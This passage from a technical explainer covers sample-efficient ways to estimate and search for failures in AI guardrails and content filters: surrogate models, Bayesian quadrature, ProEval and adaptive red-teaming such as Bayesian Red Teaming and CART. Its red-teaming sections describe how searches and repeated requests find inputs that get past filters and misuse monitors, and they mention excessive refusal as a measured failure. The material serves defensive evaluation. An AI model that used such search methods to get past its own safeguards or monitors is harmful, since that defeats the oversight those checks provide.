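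Let $z_t$ be 1 if the answer to the $t$-th question is correct, and $\hat p_t$ the prediction made before asking it. Each answer gives an estimate of the model's accuracy over the whole bank of $N$ questions,

$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j + \frac{z_t - \hat p_t}{N q_t},$$

and the final estimate is the average of these. The first term is what the factor model predicts for the whole bank, and the second corrects it by the surprise in the latest answer. Because the prediction is subtracted, only the unpredictable part of each answer adds variance. The best chance is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $\sqrt{p}$, and questions that the model will almost certainly get right or wrong both get low chances.

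Predictions are rough early in the test, so the method first favours questions that would give the most information about the new model's overall accuracy, then gradually shifts to the square-root rule. A share of the sampling stays uniform throughout, and 5% worked well in most settings. Wu and colleagues sample with replacement because their proof of the confidence intervals relies on it.

Wu and colleagues used about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with the older half as history and the newer half as test cases. They tested budgets from 2.5% to 25% of two question sets, which had about 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With a complete history, the method gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On the larger set, for example, 1,500 questions matched about 7,500 uniform ones. The equivalent number of uniform questions was 1.8 to 2.4 times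 that of the strongest competing method, even though Wu and colleagues picked that competitor's settings after seeing the test results. The 95% intervals covered the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, slightly less at the smallest budgets, and coverage showed no clear drift for newer models or for very strong or weak ones.

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. In a comparison using the same factor model, an older method produced narrower intervals once the budget exceeded roughly 10% of the questions. The older method goes through the bank in a fixed order, and each question is either asked or skipped. At those larger budgets, the new method repeated some questions, and its very uneven selection probabilities produced large weights while adding little information. A budget of 200 from a pool of 10,000 is 2%, which is well below the 10% level but also slightly below the smallest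 budget in the experiments.

A guardrail evaluator is more likely to lack these old results. The gains held up with 12% to 42% of them, but with 0.1% the advantage was modest and disappeared at the two largest budgets. Even 0.1% is about 21,000 recorded answers on the smaller question set. At the prices in the first section, judging that many guardrail results would cost about 33 dollars with a language model and about 210,000 dollars with two people.

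## Estimating the failure rate from a model of the results

Factorized Active Querying predicts the results for the whole question bank, then corrects the prediction with each new answer. An evaluator can also leave out the correction. The surrogate then learns from the results so far and predicts the result of every request in the pool, and the estimate is the average prediction. This estimate uses no sampling weights, so a single plain failure can't add 0.64 percentage points to it, as one did under active testing. But without the correction, the surrogate's errors remain in the estimate, which will be too low if the surrogate wrongly predicts that the filter blocks requests in the rare language.

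### Accepting some bias

The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and the evaluator tests 141 plain requests, as active testing would on average. The share that fail has a standard error of 0.59 percentage points. Suppose also that an earlier version of the filter missed 2 of 200 plain requests, and the surrogate pools those results with the new ones. The pooled estimate averages 0.79%, which is 0.29 points too high, but its standard error is only 0.25 points. Its root mean square error is 0.38 points, about a third less than without the old data.

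Pooling helps here if the old miss rate was below about 1.4%. Above that, the bias outweighs the reduction in variance. With ten times as many new probes, the typical errors would be 0.18 and 0.19 points, so the old results would hardly matter.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, applied this idea to testing classifiers, a year after their work on active testing. In their setting, the evaluator can see the classifier's output $f(x)$ on every input and pays only for the correct labels. The surrogate $\pi$ predicts how likely each label $y$ is, and the estimate is the average expected loss over the pool:

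$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,L(y, f(x_i)).$$

This method suits a content filter that costs almost nothing to run on the whole pool, but where people must decide which items are really harmful. If running the system is expensive, the surrogate has to predict the judged result directly, and the estimate is the average predicted chance of failure.

The evaluator retrains the surrogate as results come in, which revises the predictions for the whole pool. LURE's weights, in contrast, stay as they were when each probe was drawn, even if the surrogate was poor at the time. The evaluator can also pick probes by any rule, including always taking the probe with the highest score. When judges are inconsistent, the surrogate can reduce the effect of a wrong verdict that would enter LURE's average directly.

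However, the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate. Kossen and colleagues divide the error into a part from the finite pool, a part from the limits of the type of model used, and a part from imperfect training. In one experiment, after a single label, the first two made up 0.00013% and 0.031% of the total error. More labels reduce the error only by improving the surrogate's training.

### XWED

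Probes should therefore teach the surrogate whatever matters most for the average loss. BALD, the information about all the surrogate's parameters, ignores the loss. Kossen and colleagues weight each possible result by its loss and call the score XWED, for expected weighted disagreement. For a surrogate made of $E$ separately trained versions with predictions $\pi_e$ and average prediction $\bar\pi$, it is

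$$\mathrm{XWED}(x) = \sum_y L(y, f(x))\left[-\bar\pi(y)\log\bar\pi(y) + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\pi_e(y)\log\pi_e(y)\right].$$

If every loss were 1, this would be BALD. If a severe harm has a loss of 10 and a minor one a loss of 1, disagreement about the severe harm counts ten times as much.

With a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, XWED keeps only the failure part of BALD. For a rare-language request whose miss rate is either 40% or 1%, the failure part is 0.171 of BALD's 0.206 bits. But suppose two versions of the surrogate give one request a 1% and a 20% chance of failing, and another request an 80% and a 99% chance. Both disagreements contribute equally to the uncertainty about the average, and BALD gives each request 0.083 bits. XWED gives the first 0.076 and the second only 0.007, because most of the information from the second request would come from a pass. XWED is therefore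 a heuristic for pass/fail tests rather than a measure of information about the failure rate.

Kossen and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with every 7 removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included 7s. Over 100 runs, the surrogate estimate with XWED had a lower squared error than either LURE or uniform sampling. XWED selected mostly 7s at first, then moved on to other digits once the surrogate had learned how high the classifier's loss was on 7s. Sampling by expected loss, which suits LURE, kept selecting 7s almost exclusively, and the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits.

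These results depended on retraining the surrogate. When the surrogate was trained only on the original digits and never retrained, neither the surrogate estimate nor LURE beat uniform sampling. But on three ordinary image datasets, where the test images resembled the 40,000 training images, a surrogate that was never updated and used no test labels beat LURE when LURE used up to 50. An evaluator can't tell which situation applies before judging some probes. For the filter, the rare language would correspond to the missing 7 in the digit experiment.

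### A Gaussian process

An evaluator who reports an average prediction also needs to know how uncertain it is. A Gaussian process is a surrogate that provides both. It treats the unknown failure probabilities of all requests as jointly normal, with a mean $\mu(x)$ for each request and a covariance $k(x, x')$ for each pair. The covariance function, or kernel, determines how far a result on one request changes the prediction for another. A common choice is

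$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the requests, $\tau$ sets how far failure probabilities stray from the mean, and $\ell$ sets how far the influence of a result reaches. For text, the distance usually comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

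After one probe $x_1$ with result $y_1$ (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), the new mean and covariance are

$$\mu_1(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,\big(y_1-\mu(x_1)\big),$$

$$k_1(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{k(x,x_1)\,k(x_1,x')}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in a single result. With many probes, a matrix of their covariances takes the place of the denominator, and the formulas otherwise keep the same form.

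Suppose the evaluator expects a miss rate of 20% in the rare language, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and assumes that all requests in it share one rate. The prior variance is 0.04, and the noise variance of a pass/fail result at a 40% miss rate is 0.24. A failure on the first probe raises the predicted miss rate for every request in that language by $0.04/0.28 \times 0.8$, or 11 points, to 31%, while a pass lowers it to 17%. If the kernel also gives paraphrased requests a covariance of 0.003 with the rare language, the same failure raises their predicted miss rate by about 0.9 points.

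The standard deviation falls from 20 to 18.5 points whatever the probe's result, because the formula for the covariance does not include $y_1$. With the two-rate beliefs used earlier, an unexpected failure could leave the evaluator less certain than before, which a Gaussian process with fixed settings cannot represent.

### Bayesian quadrature

The average of jointly normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean and variance follow directly from the predictions for the pool:

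$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mu_t(x_j), \qquad V_t = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{j'=1}^{N}k_t(x_j,x_{j'}),$$

where $S$ is the average failure probability over the pool and $t$ is the number of probes so far. This method is Bayesian quadrature, "quadrature" being an old word for computing the area under a curve. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, credit the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan with popularising it in the late 1980s. They also show that school mathematics contains a special case. If the prior is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, the estimate of an area is exactly the trapezoidal rule.

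If the prior mean is zero, the estimate is a weighted sum of the results, like LURE's, but the weights come from the kernel instead of the selection chances, and some can be negative. Mahsereci and Karvonen stress that the error bar also comes from the prior and does not depend on the scatter of the results. $V_t$ would be just as small after 200 results that all contradicted the prior as after 200 that confirmed it.

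To choose the next probe, the evaluator calculates how much each candidate would shrink the variance of the average:

$$V_t - V_{t+1} = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j k_t(x_j,x)\right)^2}{k_t(x,x)+\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator is large for a request that has much in common with the rest of the pool, and the denominator penalises noisy results.

For the filter, we assume that each group's miss rate is independent of the others and has the prior uncertainty shown in the table. Each group's noise variance is the variance of a pass/fail result at the group's true miss rate.

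| Group | Prior standard deviation of miss rate | Share of the average's variance | Fall in that variance from the first probe | Probes chosen out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 points | 64% | 0.3% | 131 |
| Paraphrased | 3 points | 23% | 0.4% | 49 |
| Rarely tested language | 20 points | 13% | 1.8% | 20 |

The first probe goes to the rare language, as it did under expected information gain. Later probes spread out, and the final split is close to the 144, 45 and 11 of the best fixed quotas. The standard deviation of the average falls from 0.56 to 0.41 points, compared with 0.62 under the quotas. The whole difference from the quotas comes from the prior, which reduces the standard deviation as much as about 260 extra probes would. The smaller error bar is justified only if the prior reflects what the evaluator actually knows, rather than numbers they made up.

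### Shrinking the variance and gaining information

The earlier objection to entropy was that it ignores how far apart the possible values are. For a normal distribution the objection disappears, because the entropy depends only on the variance: it is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e V)$ bits. The information that a probe gives about the average is therefore

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{V_t}{V_{t+1}} = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2),$$

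where $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's result and the average. The probe that leaves the smallest variance also gives the most information, as *Active Multi-Information Source Bayesian Quadrature* (2019) points out. In the table, the first rare-language probe gives 0.013 bits about the average, and all 200 probes together give 0.45.

The variance under this surrogate doesn't depend on the results, so the evaluator can choose all 200 probes before running any of them and do as well as with an adaptive design.

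That convenience ends when the kernel's settings are unknown. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) notes that people usually learn the settings from the results as they come in, so the best next probe depends on those results. It also depends on them when the surrogate rules out negative values. A normal prior for the plain requests with mean 0.5% and standard deviation 0.5 percentage points puts a 16% chance on a miss rate below zero. One remedy is to model the square root of the quantity. *Sampling for Inference in Probabilistic Models with Fast Bayesian Quadrature* (2014) shows that the uncertainty is then larger where the predicted value is high. For a guardrail, this would draw more probes to a group once failures appeared in it.

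### ProEval: a prior from other models

The evaluator still needs a mean and a kernel. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, derives them from earlier models' results. In its main version, the prior mean for a test input is the share of earlier models that failed on it, and the covariance between two inputs measures how often the same models failed on both. The evaluator then picks test inputs using the variance formula above and reports the average prediction.

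When an input has no such record, ProEval compares prompts by their embeddings, either unchanged or further trained on old results. It can also use only source models whose past results resemble the target's, since unsuitable ones can make the estimate much worse. It gives no estimate if the target's cluster contains fewer than three models.

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine datasets, each cut down to between 700 and 2,000 inputs. Using 1% of the inputs, or 7 to 20 probes, the main version of their method estimated the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with an average error of 1.5 points across the nine datasets, compared with 6.7 points for random sampling. On the four datasets where they report this comparison, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many samples to come within one point of the true error rate.

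The multiples count the samples needed before the error first falls to one percentage point, which only someone who already knows the true failure rate can observe. ProEval often reached that error after one or two probes. Two pass/fail results don't carry enough information to estimate a failure rate that closely, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the other models' records. A developer would have such records when testing the tenth version of a filter, but not the first.

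Four of the datasets concern safety. The models rate content for harm, and Huang and colleagues compare the ratings with human labels. This is close to testing a filter, although a "failure" can be either harmless content rated as harmful or harm that the model missed. The table summarises the results for all the tested models, again with a 1% budget.

| Dataset | Content | Models | Median error, random | Median error, ProEval | Largest error, ProEval | Models on which ProEval beat random |
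|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Chatbot conversations | 16 | 5.0 points | 0.4 points | 1.2 points | 16 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 16 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 14.2 | 12 |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 16 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 18.4 | 11 |
| DIVE | Generated images | 14 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 10 |

The typical gain is large, but the worst error was at least 14 points on three of the four datasets. The variance does not indicate when such an error has occurred, because it depends on the prior and on which probes were run.

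Embeddings worked much less well than records. On DICES, Huang and colleagues tried ten variants that used prompt embeddings to choose probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all ten did worse than random sampling, with errors of 10.5 to 26.7 points against 10.0. The version with untrained embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine datasets when no model had results on the dataset, which is the test closest to evaluating a new guardrail on a new set of attacks. Oddly, the same embeddings beat it on only two of nine when similar models' results on the dataset supplied the prior mean. Each of these figures comes from a single run because the choice of probes involves no chance, so some of the successes may be luck.

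Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimator is unbiased, but in a different sense from LURE. LURE's estimate is correct on average over repeated tests of the same system. The ProEval proof assumes that the target and the source models are all draws from one Gaussian process, and shows that a prior learned from the source models gives, on average, the same estimate as the true prior would. This doesn't rule out bias for a particular guardrail. The error bound is useful only when the source models outnumber the test inputs, and the experiments had at most 15 source models.

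A more important property of the main version for guardrails is that it learns zero variance for any input on which every source model gave the same result. Suppose all the earlier guardrails blocked every request in the rare language. The surrogate then predicts no failures there, the variance formula gives no reason to probe those requests, and even an observed failure would leave the estimate unchanged. Adaptive testing had the same problem, but here the evaluator also gets an error bar calculated as if the 40 missing failures were impossible.

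### Keeping every surrogate that fits

An evaluator without a trustworthy prior can instead find the range of failure rates compatible with the results so far. This range comes from the version space, the set of all surrogates that fit those results. If all of them predict that 90 of the plain and paraphrased requests get through, but some predict no misses in the rare language and others predict 100, the failure rate lies between 0.9% and 1.9%. The next probes should then be in the rare language, where the predictions of the surrogates at the two extremes differ.

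Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use this approach to audit fairness. They measure how well a model ranks inputs by its AUC, which for a toxicity filter is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The audited quantity is the difference in AUC between two groups of people. The auditor already has the correct labels and pays for the system's scores:

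1. Query a starting sample that covers both groups.
2. Train two surrogates that reproduce the observed scores to within a tolerance, one making the AUC gap as large as possible and the other as small as possible.
3. Take the two gaps as the ends of an interval and the midpoint as the estimate, and stop if the interval is narrow enough.
4. Otherwise, query the inputs on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, and return to step 2.

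The surrogates are copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They only have to rank the candidates usefully, not imitate the audited system closely.

Hartmann and colleagues tried this on a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, used to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below a threshold.

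| Method | Hate speech, error 0.02 | Hate speech, error 0.05 | GPT-4.1-mini, error 0.02 | GPT-4.1-mini, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version space, queries chosen by disagreement | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Version space, queries spread evenly over groups | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Evenly spread queries, no surrogate | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |

The headline reduction in queries is 41-fold, from 5,956 to 144. Most of it comes from using surrogates, which alone cuts the number to 457. Choosing the queries by disagreement cuts it by a further factor of three. The 5,956 figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652.

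GPT-4.1-mini was harder to audit. Its true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported no gap would have been within 0.05 of the true value. For the first 100 to 120 queries, the method had larger errors than plain sampling, probably because BERT is so unlike the audited model. By 250 queries, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.043 for plain sampling.

If the version space contained the audited system and training found the true extremes, the interval would always contain the true gap. In practice, the interval contained the true gap 95.4% of the time for the hate-speech classifier and less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited system differ in design.

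This method could be used to audit a filter that returns a numerical score for each request, by estimating the failure rate instead of the AUC gap. It fits less well when a system returns only pass or fail and answers with some randomness, because one result rarely rules out any miss rate. Retraining two networks in every round also takes a lot of computing time, which Hartmann and colleagues concede is awkward for a method meant to make audits affordable.

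## Adaptive red-teaming: searching for failures with a surrogate

A developer who wants to repair the filter needs examples of what it misses, but tests designed to estimate an average find few of them. An evaluator can expect 2.6 failures from 200 random probes and about 8.6 from active testing. Someone who already knew each group's miss rate could find about 45 by sending all 100 requests in the rarely tested language and 100 of the paraphrases.

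Forty of the 45 would show the same weakness, though, so the developer would learn little from the last few dozen. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the aim as finding as many failures as possible within a fixed number of queries, while keeping the similarity among them below a set limit. The evaluator can use the same loop and kinds of surrogate as in sequential design, but the acquisition function must now favor probes that are likely to reveal a new kind of failure, even if their results would barely change the estimated average.

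### Ranking candidates by predicted failure

Most search scores come from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual form, in which a Gaussian process predicts a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every candidate. For a guardrail, the function could be a judge's harm score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a failure.

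Expected improvement is the average amount by which the next result would exceed the highest score so far, $f^*$:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^*,0)\big] = (\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. It rises with both the predicted score and the uncertainty. According to *Thinking inside the box* (2022), it works well in practice, but more sophisticated scores beat it when results are noisy or the function has many peaks. Guardrail tests often have both problems.

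The upper confidence bound is $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) explain why both terms are needed in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Choosing inputs by mean alone tends to trap the search on a minor peak, and choosing by uncertainty alone wastes probes where high scores are unlikely. They prove that, for common kernels and a suitable $\kappa$, the average gap between the scores found and the highest possible score shrinks towards zero with more probes, provided the surrogate is right. For a pool of 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, their formula sets $\kappa$ at about 5 for the first probe and 6.8 for the 200th, so uncertainty would dominate the ranking throughout a small test.

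Superlevel-set sampling looks for everything above a threshold $\lambda$ instead of the single highest point. Huang and colleagues use it in ProEval, the system that also estimates average failure rates, with the score

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mu+\beta\sigma \ge \lambda\big]\,\sigma^2.$$

The first factor is 1 for candidates likely enough to fail and 0 for the rest. With $\beta = 0$, a candidate qualifies if it has at least an even chance of failing, and the search picks the most uncertain of those that qualify.

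The table compares the three scores on four candidates, with $f^* = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\kappa = 2$ and $\beta = 0$. Bold marks the candidate each score would choose. (The surrogate treats the scores as normal, so it ignores the limits at 0 and 1.)

| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failing | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound | Superlevel-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
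| A | 0.58 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.012 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.12 | 57% | 0.018 | 0.76 | **0.014** |
| C | 0.45 | 0.22 | 41% | **0.032** | 0.89 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.36 | 20% | 0.024 | **0.92** | 0 |

None of them selects A, even though it is almost certain to fail. Expected improvement skips A because A is unlikely to score much above 0.6, the worst failure already found. That is reasonable when the goal is to find the single most harmful result, but not when it is to collect failures. Superlevel-set sampling skips A because its result would do little to improve the surrogate.

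The settings affect the choice as much as the formulas do. With $\kappa = 1$, the upper confidence bound would choose C. With $\beta = -1$, only A would qualify for superlevel-set sampling. With $\beta = 1$, all four would qualify, so the search would choose D.

A search can also aim to map the edge of a failure region. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) distinguishes this aim from both finding the maximum and learning the whole function. Mapping the edge might suit a developer deciding where to set a filter's blocking threshold.

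### Bayesian Red Teaming

Lee and colleagues' method, Bayesian Red Teaming, is an early use of this approach on language models. It searches a large pool of texts:

1. Run and judge a random sample from the pool.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the harm scores, using sentence embeddings to measure how similar two texts are.
3. Compute expected improvement for the remaining texts, after subtracting a penalty for resembling the failures already found.
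4. Run a varied batch of high-scoring texts, add the results and return to step 2.

The penalty uses Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text in a set shares words and short phrases with the others, then averages the results. Lower values mean more varied wording. The evaluator can calculate this before running a text, so the penalty lowers the predicted score without adding uncertainty. The method adjusts the penalty's weight during the search to keep the failures diverse enough.

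Lee and colleagues also changed expected improvement to suit the new aim. When they calculate the score to beat, they cap earlier harm scores at the failure threshold, so a new failure counts as an improvement even if it is milder than the worst one so far. In the table above, this would lower $f^*$ from 0.6 to 0.5 and make A the best choice, with an expected improvement of 0.081 compared with 0.065 for C.

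The main tests used BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, and a classifier to judge whether its replies were offensive. The table shows results for a pool of a million machine-written messages and a limit of 20,000 queries.

| Method | Queries that produced a failure | Self-BLEU of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages from the pool | 0.8% | 51.6 |
| Surrogate, choosing from the pool | 10.3% | 50.8 |
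| Messages that look most offensive themselves | 7.8% | 51.9 |
| Surrogate that also sees how offensive each message looks | 12.4% | 50.8 |
| Language model trained on known failures | 12.0% | 58.9 |
| Surrogate, choosing and editing messages | 39.1% | 48.6 |
| The same, also seeing how offensive each message looks | 41.2% | 46.2 |

The best version found about 8,200 failures, over three times as many as the trained language model's 2,400, and their wording was more varied. The trained model had an advantage because its training used the chatbot's replies to the entire pool.

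Much of the gain came from editing, where a second surrogate predicts which small changes to a chosen message will raise the harm score. Without editing, the first surrogate only modestly beat a simple ranking of messages by how offensive they looked. On two of the other four pools, the results were nearly equal, with 4.8% for both methods on one and 57.5% for the surrogate against 57.2% for the ranking on the other. An evaluator who has an offensiveness score that is easy to compute should try ranking by it before building a surrogate.

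It is also unclear how much would carry over to 200 probes, a hundredth of the budget in this test. Frazier notes that most successful uses of Bayesian optimisation have no more than 20 input dimensions, while sentence embeddings usually have hundreds. A surrogate that starts with no data would have few results to learn from during most of a small test.

Judge errors do more damage in a search than in a random sample. Lee and colleagues warn that their classifier can mark harmless replies as offensive. If it does so for a particular kind of reply, the surrogate will predict failures where there are none, and the search will test more inputs that produce such replies. A person should therefore check the failures a search reports, which takes less time than judging every probe.

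### ProEval's three searches

ProEval handles the cold start by pretraining its surrogate on other models' results. Its simplest search applies superlevel-set sampling to a fixed pool. Its second search prompts a language model with the highest-scoring questions as examples and has it write a harder one. Huang and colleagues found that the new questions are often too similar to the examples, so the third search also picks a topic and prompts for a question on that topic that is difficult in the same way. It picks topics using an upper confidence bound on each topic's failure rate.

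The experiments tested these searches on reasoning questions, where a failure is a wrong answer, rather than on guardrails. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 questions per run, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new ones. The results below are for surrogates that use unmodified embeddings.

| Search | Failures, general reasoning | Diversity | Failures, mathematics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
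| Pool, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, superlevel-set sampling | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New questions, high-scoring examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| The same, with a chosen topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Superlevel-set sampling found about three to four times as many failures as random choice from the same pool, with a small loss of diversity. Choosing high-scoring examples instead of random ones roughly doubled the failure rate on general reasoning and quadrupled it on mathematics, so the surrogate clearly helped. Adding topics helped less consistently. On general reasoning it produced fewer failures than unguided writing, but when five other models wrote the questions, it produced 2.7 to 4 times as many.

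The diversity score averages the evenness of the spread over topics with half of a measure of how widely the embeddings spread. Both measures have a maximum of 1, so the score as defined cannot exceed 0.75, although Huang and colleagues describe 0.90 or more as a sign of highly distinct failures. The values of 0.73 and 0.74 are therefore close to the maximum.

Newly written questions also need correct reference answers. Four authors checked a sample of 80 questions and found that 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's reference answers were correct. On most of the questions Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, the tested model made the same mistake, so its failure was not counted.

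### CART and the comparison with fixed cases

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, take the idea further with a loop of three language models. A challenger writes each probe, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The system first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that it mostly chooses categories by Thompson sampling, which needs no embeddings. For a category with $n$ probes and $f$ failures, it draws a plausible failure rate at random,

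$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1),$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few probes has widely scattered draws, so it still gets a turn from time to time.

Suppose ten plain requests and ten paraphrased ones have all passed, and one of two requests in the rare language has failed. An evaluator using this rule would then send the next probe to the rare language with a probability of 94%.

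Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying fixed benchmark cases on seven target models, using three collections with 4,090 cases in total. CART found failures at a higher rate than replay for every target that had a baseline. The gap was largest for agents using simulated tools, where replay found almost no failures.

This comparison doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed, because CART also writes new probes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that rewrites the cases without learning from results. The two conditions also test partly different things. One collection consists of harmful requests and malicious tasks, but CART found high failure rates on it for made-up facts and excessive refusal, while susceptibility to jailbreaks was among the lowest. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

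By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that several adaptive steps succeeded no more often than repeating the first step against monitors meant to catch misuse of Google's Gemini. (The probes in the title are detectors, not test inputs.) Because rewriting can make a harmful request harmless, an attack counted only if it got past the monitor and a judge found the response harmful in light of the original request.

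Repeating the same request is a strong baseline for language models in general. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 31% with one attempt per request, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts, though it used a different judge. An adaptive search should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of runs.

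### Why the failure rate is not a rate in use

Of the 200 searched probes at the start of this section, 22.5% were failures, about 17 times the filter's true rate. The search inflates the raw share, as the quotas for hard groups do, by oversampling requests that the filter tends to miss. A better search would produce a higher share for the same filter.

The failure rate CART measures can depend heavily on the choice of challenger. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested a single target (Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot) with all 49 pairings of seven challengers and seven judges. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, while replaying fixed cases gave 0% to 5.5%. The choice of challenger accounted for 74% of the variation between pairings and the choice of judge for 6%. The remaining 20% came from the particular pairing or from chance, which can't be separated because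 each pairing was run only once.

A search's failure rate does not become a more reliable estimate of failures in use when it stops changing, because it still covers only the cases the search chose. With GPT-5.5 as the challenger, the average failure rate over the seven judges was 57.7% after 225 cases and 57.8% after 285, but the rates for individual judges had settled at values from 27.7% to 77.0%.

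The shares of the budget are equally misleading if read as a measure of how common problems are. In one CART run of 99 probes, the first 12 found nothing, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to two risk categories. Zhang and colleagues say that such shares show where the search sent its probes and do not estimate real-world prevalence. A category gets more probes because earlier ones found failures, regardless of how often users make such requests.

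The reweighting used in active testing is rarely possible here, because a search that always takes the top candidate gives the rest no chance of selection. Newly written probes are even harder to reweight, because nobody knows how likely they are to appear in ordinary use. An evaluator who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate has to reserve some randomly sampled probes to estimate the rate.

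The individual failures are still real. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red-teaming as an existence proof, and a confirmed failure needs repair regardless of how the evaluator found it.

### Returning to one weakness

Each failure raises the surrogate's predictions for similar inputs, so the next probe tends to resemble the last one that found a failure. Thompson sampling has the same tendency. After 20 probes in the rare language, eight of them failures, the miss rate there is fairly well known, but the rule still chooses that language 98% of the time. It will continue until the requests run out, because it favors further failures whether or not they teach the developer anything.

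Diversity measures counteract this, but each one detects only some kinds of repetition. The Self-BLEU scores above are based on single words and word pairs, so two paraphrases with little vocabulary in common look diverse. Embeddings are better at recognising paraphrases. CART instead prompts its challenger to vary features such as the setting, role, language or format, and records what changed. To keep prompts short, it gives the challenger only the 12 most recent probes and the five with the highest risk scores. Zhang and colleagues concede that an old pattern can return once it drops off that list.

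All of these compare the texts of failures, but a developer wants to know their causes. The 40 failures in the rare language might cover 40 subjects and share few words, so they would look diverse even though they could all occur because the filter reads the language poorly. A more direct check is to repair the filter for a few of the failures and rerun the others. Those that the filter now handles correctly probably had the same cause.

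Diversity among the failures also doesn't show how much of the input space the search skipped. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats coverage as a separate constraint on the search. CART gets some coverage by first probing each category once, but one probe can miss a problem, because a request in the rare language would pass 60% of the time. Thompson sampling would probably return to the language, since one pass is little evidence about the failure rate, but only if the language was on the list of categories.

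### When a search finds nothing

Suppose 200 searched probes all pass. The 1.5% upper bound for 200 clean random probes does not apply, because the search didn't sample from the pool at random. The result shows that this search, with this surrogate, challenger and budget, found no failure. That is more reassuring if the search was likely to find a weakness that existed. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. For the filter, the evaluator could run the whole search several times, from fresh starts, on a version that deliberately lets one small group of requests through. If the search usually misses that group, finding nothing in the real filter is weak evidence of safety.

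## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

A search can show that a rare failure exists, but the developer also needs to know how often it would happen in use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million responses would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 200 random probes would miss it 99.98% of the time.

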